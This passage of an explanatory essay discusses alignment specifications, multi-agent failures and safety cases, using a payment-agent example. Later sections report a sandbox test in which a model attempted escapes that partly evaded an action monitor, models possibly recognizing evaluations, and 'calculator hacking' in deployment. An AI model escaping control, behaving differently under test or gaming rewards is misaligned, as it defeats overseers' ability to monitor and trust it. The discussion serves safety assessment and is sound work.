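- What they want changes over time, and AI systems may themselves change it.

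Disagreement can leave a group without any consistent ranking. Suppose three managers vote on whether their agent should pay small suppliers first, pay the oldest invoices first, or collect discounts for early payment:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Small suppliers | Oldest invoices | Discounts |
| Ben | Oldest invoices | Discounts | Small suppliers |
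| Carla | Discounts | Small suppliers | Oldest invoices |

The three voters prefer small suppliers to the oldest invoices, the oldest invoices to discounts, and discounts to small suppliers, each by two votes to one. No policy can satisfy the majority on every comparison. Großmann cites related results from voting theory showing that no single objective can have every property we might reasonably want.

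Großmann also warns against choosing the specification after seeing the result. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, people might reasonably have said it did what its users intended. If transformers later caused great harm, someone judging by consequences could call the same system misaligned. An auditor needs a specification fixed in advance, because otherwise no test could count in the system's favor.

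Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that people reach through a fair process, so that nobody has to find a single correct set of values. Großmann thinks this is more plausible but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but that may still be progress, since people who disagree about an outcome can often agree on how to decide. The managers could take turns or let the finance director choose. Many useful specifications also don't depend on a theory of human values, and people with very different politics can agree, for example, that an agent shouldn't pay the same invoice twice.

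### Can safe agents form a harmful group?

Großmann's other main objection is that alignment "does not compose", so well-behaved systems can produce bad results together. In one study that Großmann cites, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same ethical principles. In another, agents' tendency to conform pushed a whole population toward the opposite of what each agent favored by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

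A group of agents can get stuck even if every agent provably meets its specification. Suppose three companies have empty accounts. The first owes the second $500, the second owes the third $500, and the third owes the first $500. Each company's agent must never overdraw the account, so each waits for money to arrive before paying. All three agents obey the rule, but none of the debts is ever paid.

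Someone who looks at the whole group can solve this easily by canceling the debts. Similarly, a verifier can prove properties of a group if it has a specification and a model for the whole group. Großmann replies that the same problem comes back when the group deals with other groups, people and institutions. This is a serious problem for guarantees of good outcomes, because they usually depend on what everyone else does.

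But some guarantees still hold in a larger system. If a guard caps an agent's spending regardless of what messages the agent receives, the cap holds even when the messages come from a thousand other agents. The three companies may never get paid, but none of them will be overdrawn. A proof about one agent therefore carries over when it makes no assumptions about the others, though limiting each company's losses doesn't ensure that the economy works.

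### How a safety case fits the pieces together

No single method covers everything, so a company can combine several in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI safety case might use: the system can't cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI systems judge it safe.

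Suppose a payment agent will handle 100,000 invoices a year, and the company wants to limit its losses from wrong payments. Its safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $500, and no day's total exceeds $25,000 | A proof about the guard | Every payment goes through the guard, and the hardware works |
| Fewer than 3 in 10,000 payments are wrong | 10,000 tests without a failure | The tests are representative and independent, and don't change the agent's behavior |
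| Nobody overlooks a series of wrong payments for more than five working days | Records of weekly account checks | The accountant can recognize a wrong payment |

If all the claims hold, the company can expect at most 30 wrong payments a year, costing up to $15,000. If the agent behaved well only because it recognized the tests, the second claim has no support, but the other two still limit the loss to $125,000 before someone notices. The tests give a better estimate of the usual loss than the proof, which limits the worst case. Writing the argument out also shows the company that it should look for ways to make payments without the guard, since any of these would undermine the whole case.

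If tests and monitoring each miss a dangerous agent 10 percent of the time, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent only if their failures are independent. If the same ability lets the agent recognize both tests and monitors, they may fail together, and the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

A safer method is to measure each defense on the cases that got past the previous one. UK AISI's sandbox test, as 凤凰网科技 describes it, makes this possible. Researchers asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, to break out of a simulated restricted environment. It refused in 64 percent of runs. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts it did make succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that environment, about 16 percent of runs there got past both the model's refusals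 and the monitor. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening. A safety case that relied on last year's monitoring results could therefore be out of date.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument for frontier models. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The report gives four separate arguments that such misalignment is very unlikely, based on earlier models, experiments with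 deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and an alignment assessment. It acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment and perhaps some of the evidence from earlier models, so the four arguments aren't fully independent.

A developer has an interest in the conclusion of its own safety case, so outside review matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's safety case for the evaluator METR. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on a developer's report can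 find gaps in its reasoning but can't check the evidence independently.

A safety case can also include predictions that later events will test. Before a model's release, Williams and colleagues choose a method of measuring misbehavior and record a forecast. Afterward, they apply the same method to real conversations. When calculator hacking turned out to be 21 times as common as they had predicted, they could trace most of the error to the test environment. A company could test its payment agent's safety case the same way. If the company predicts at most 30 wrong payments in a year and its accountant finds 12 in the first month, the company should stop relying on the safety case and find out which assumption was wrong.
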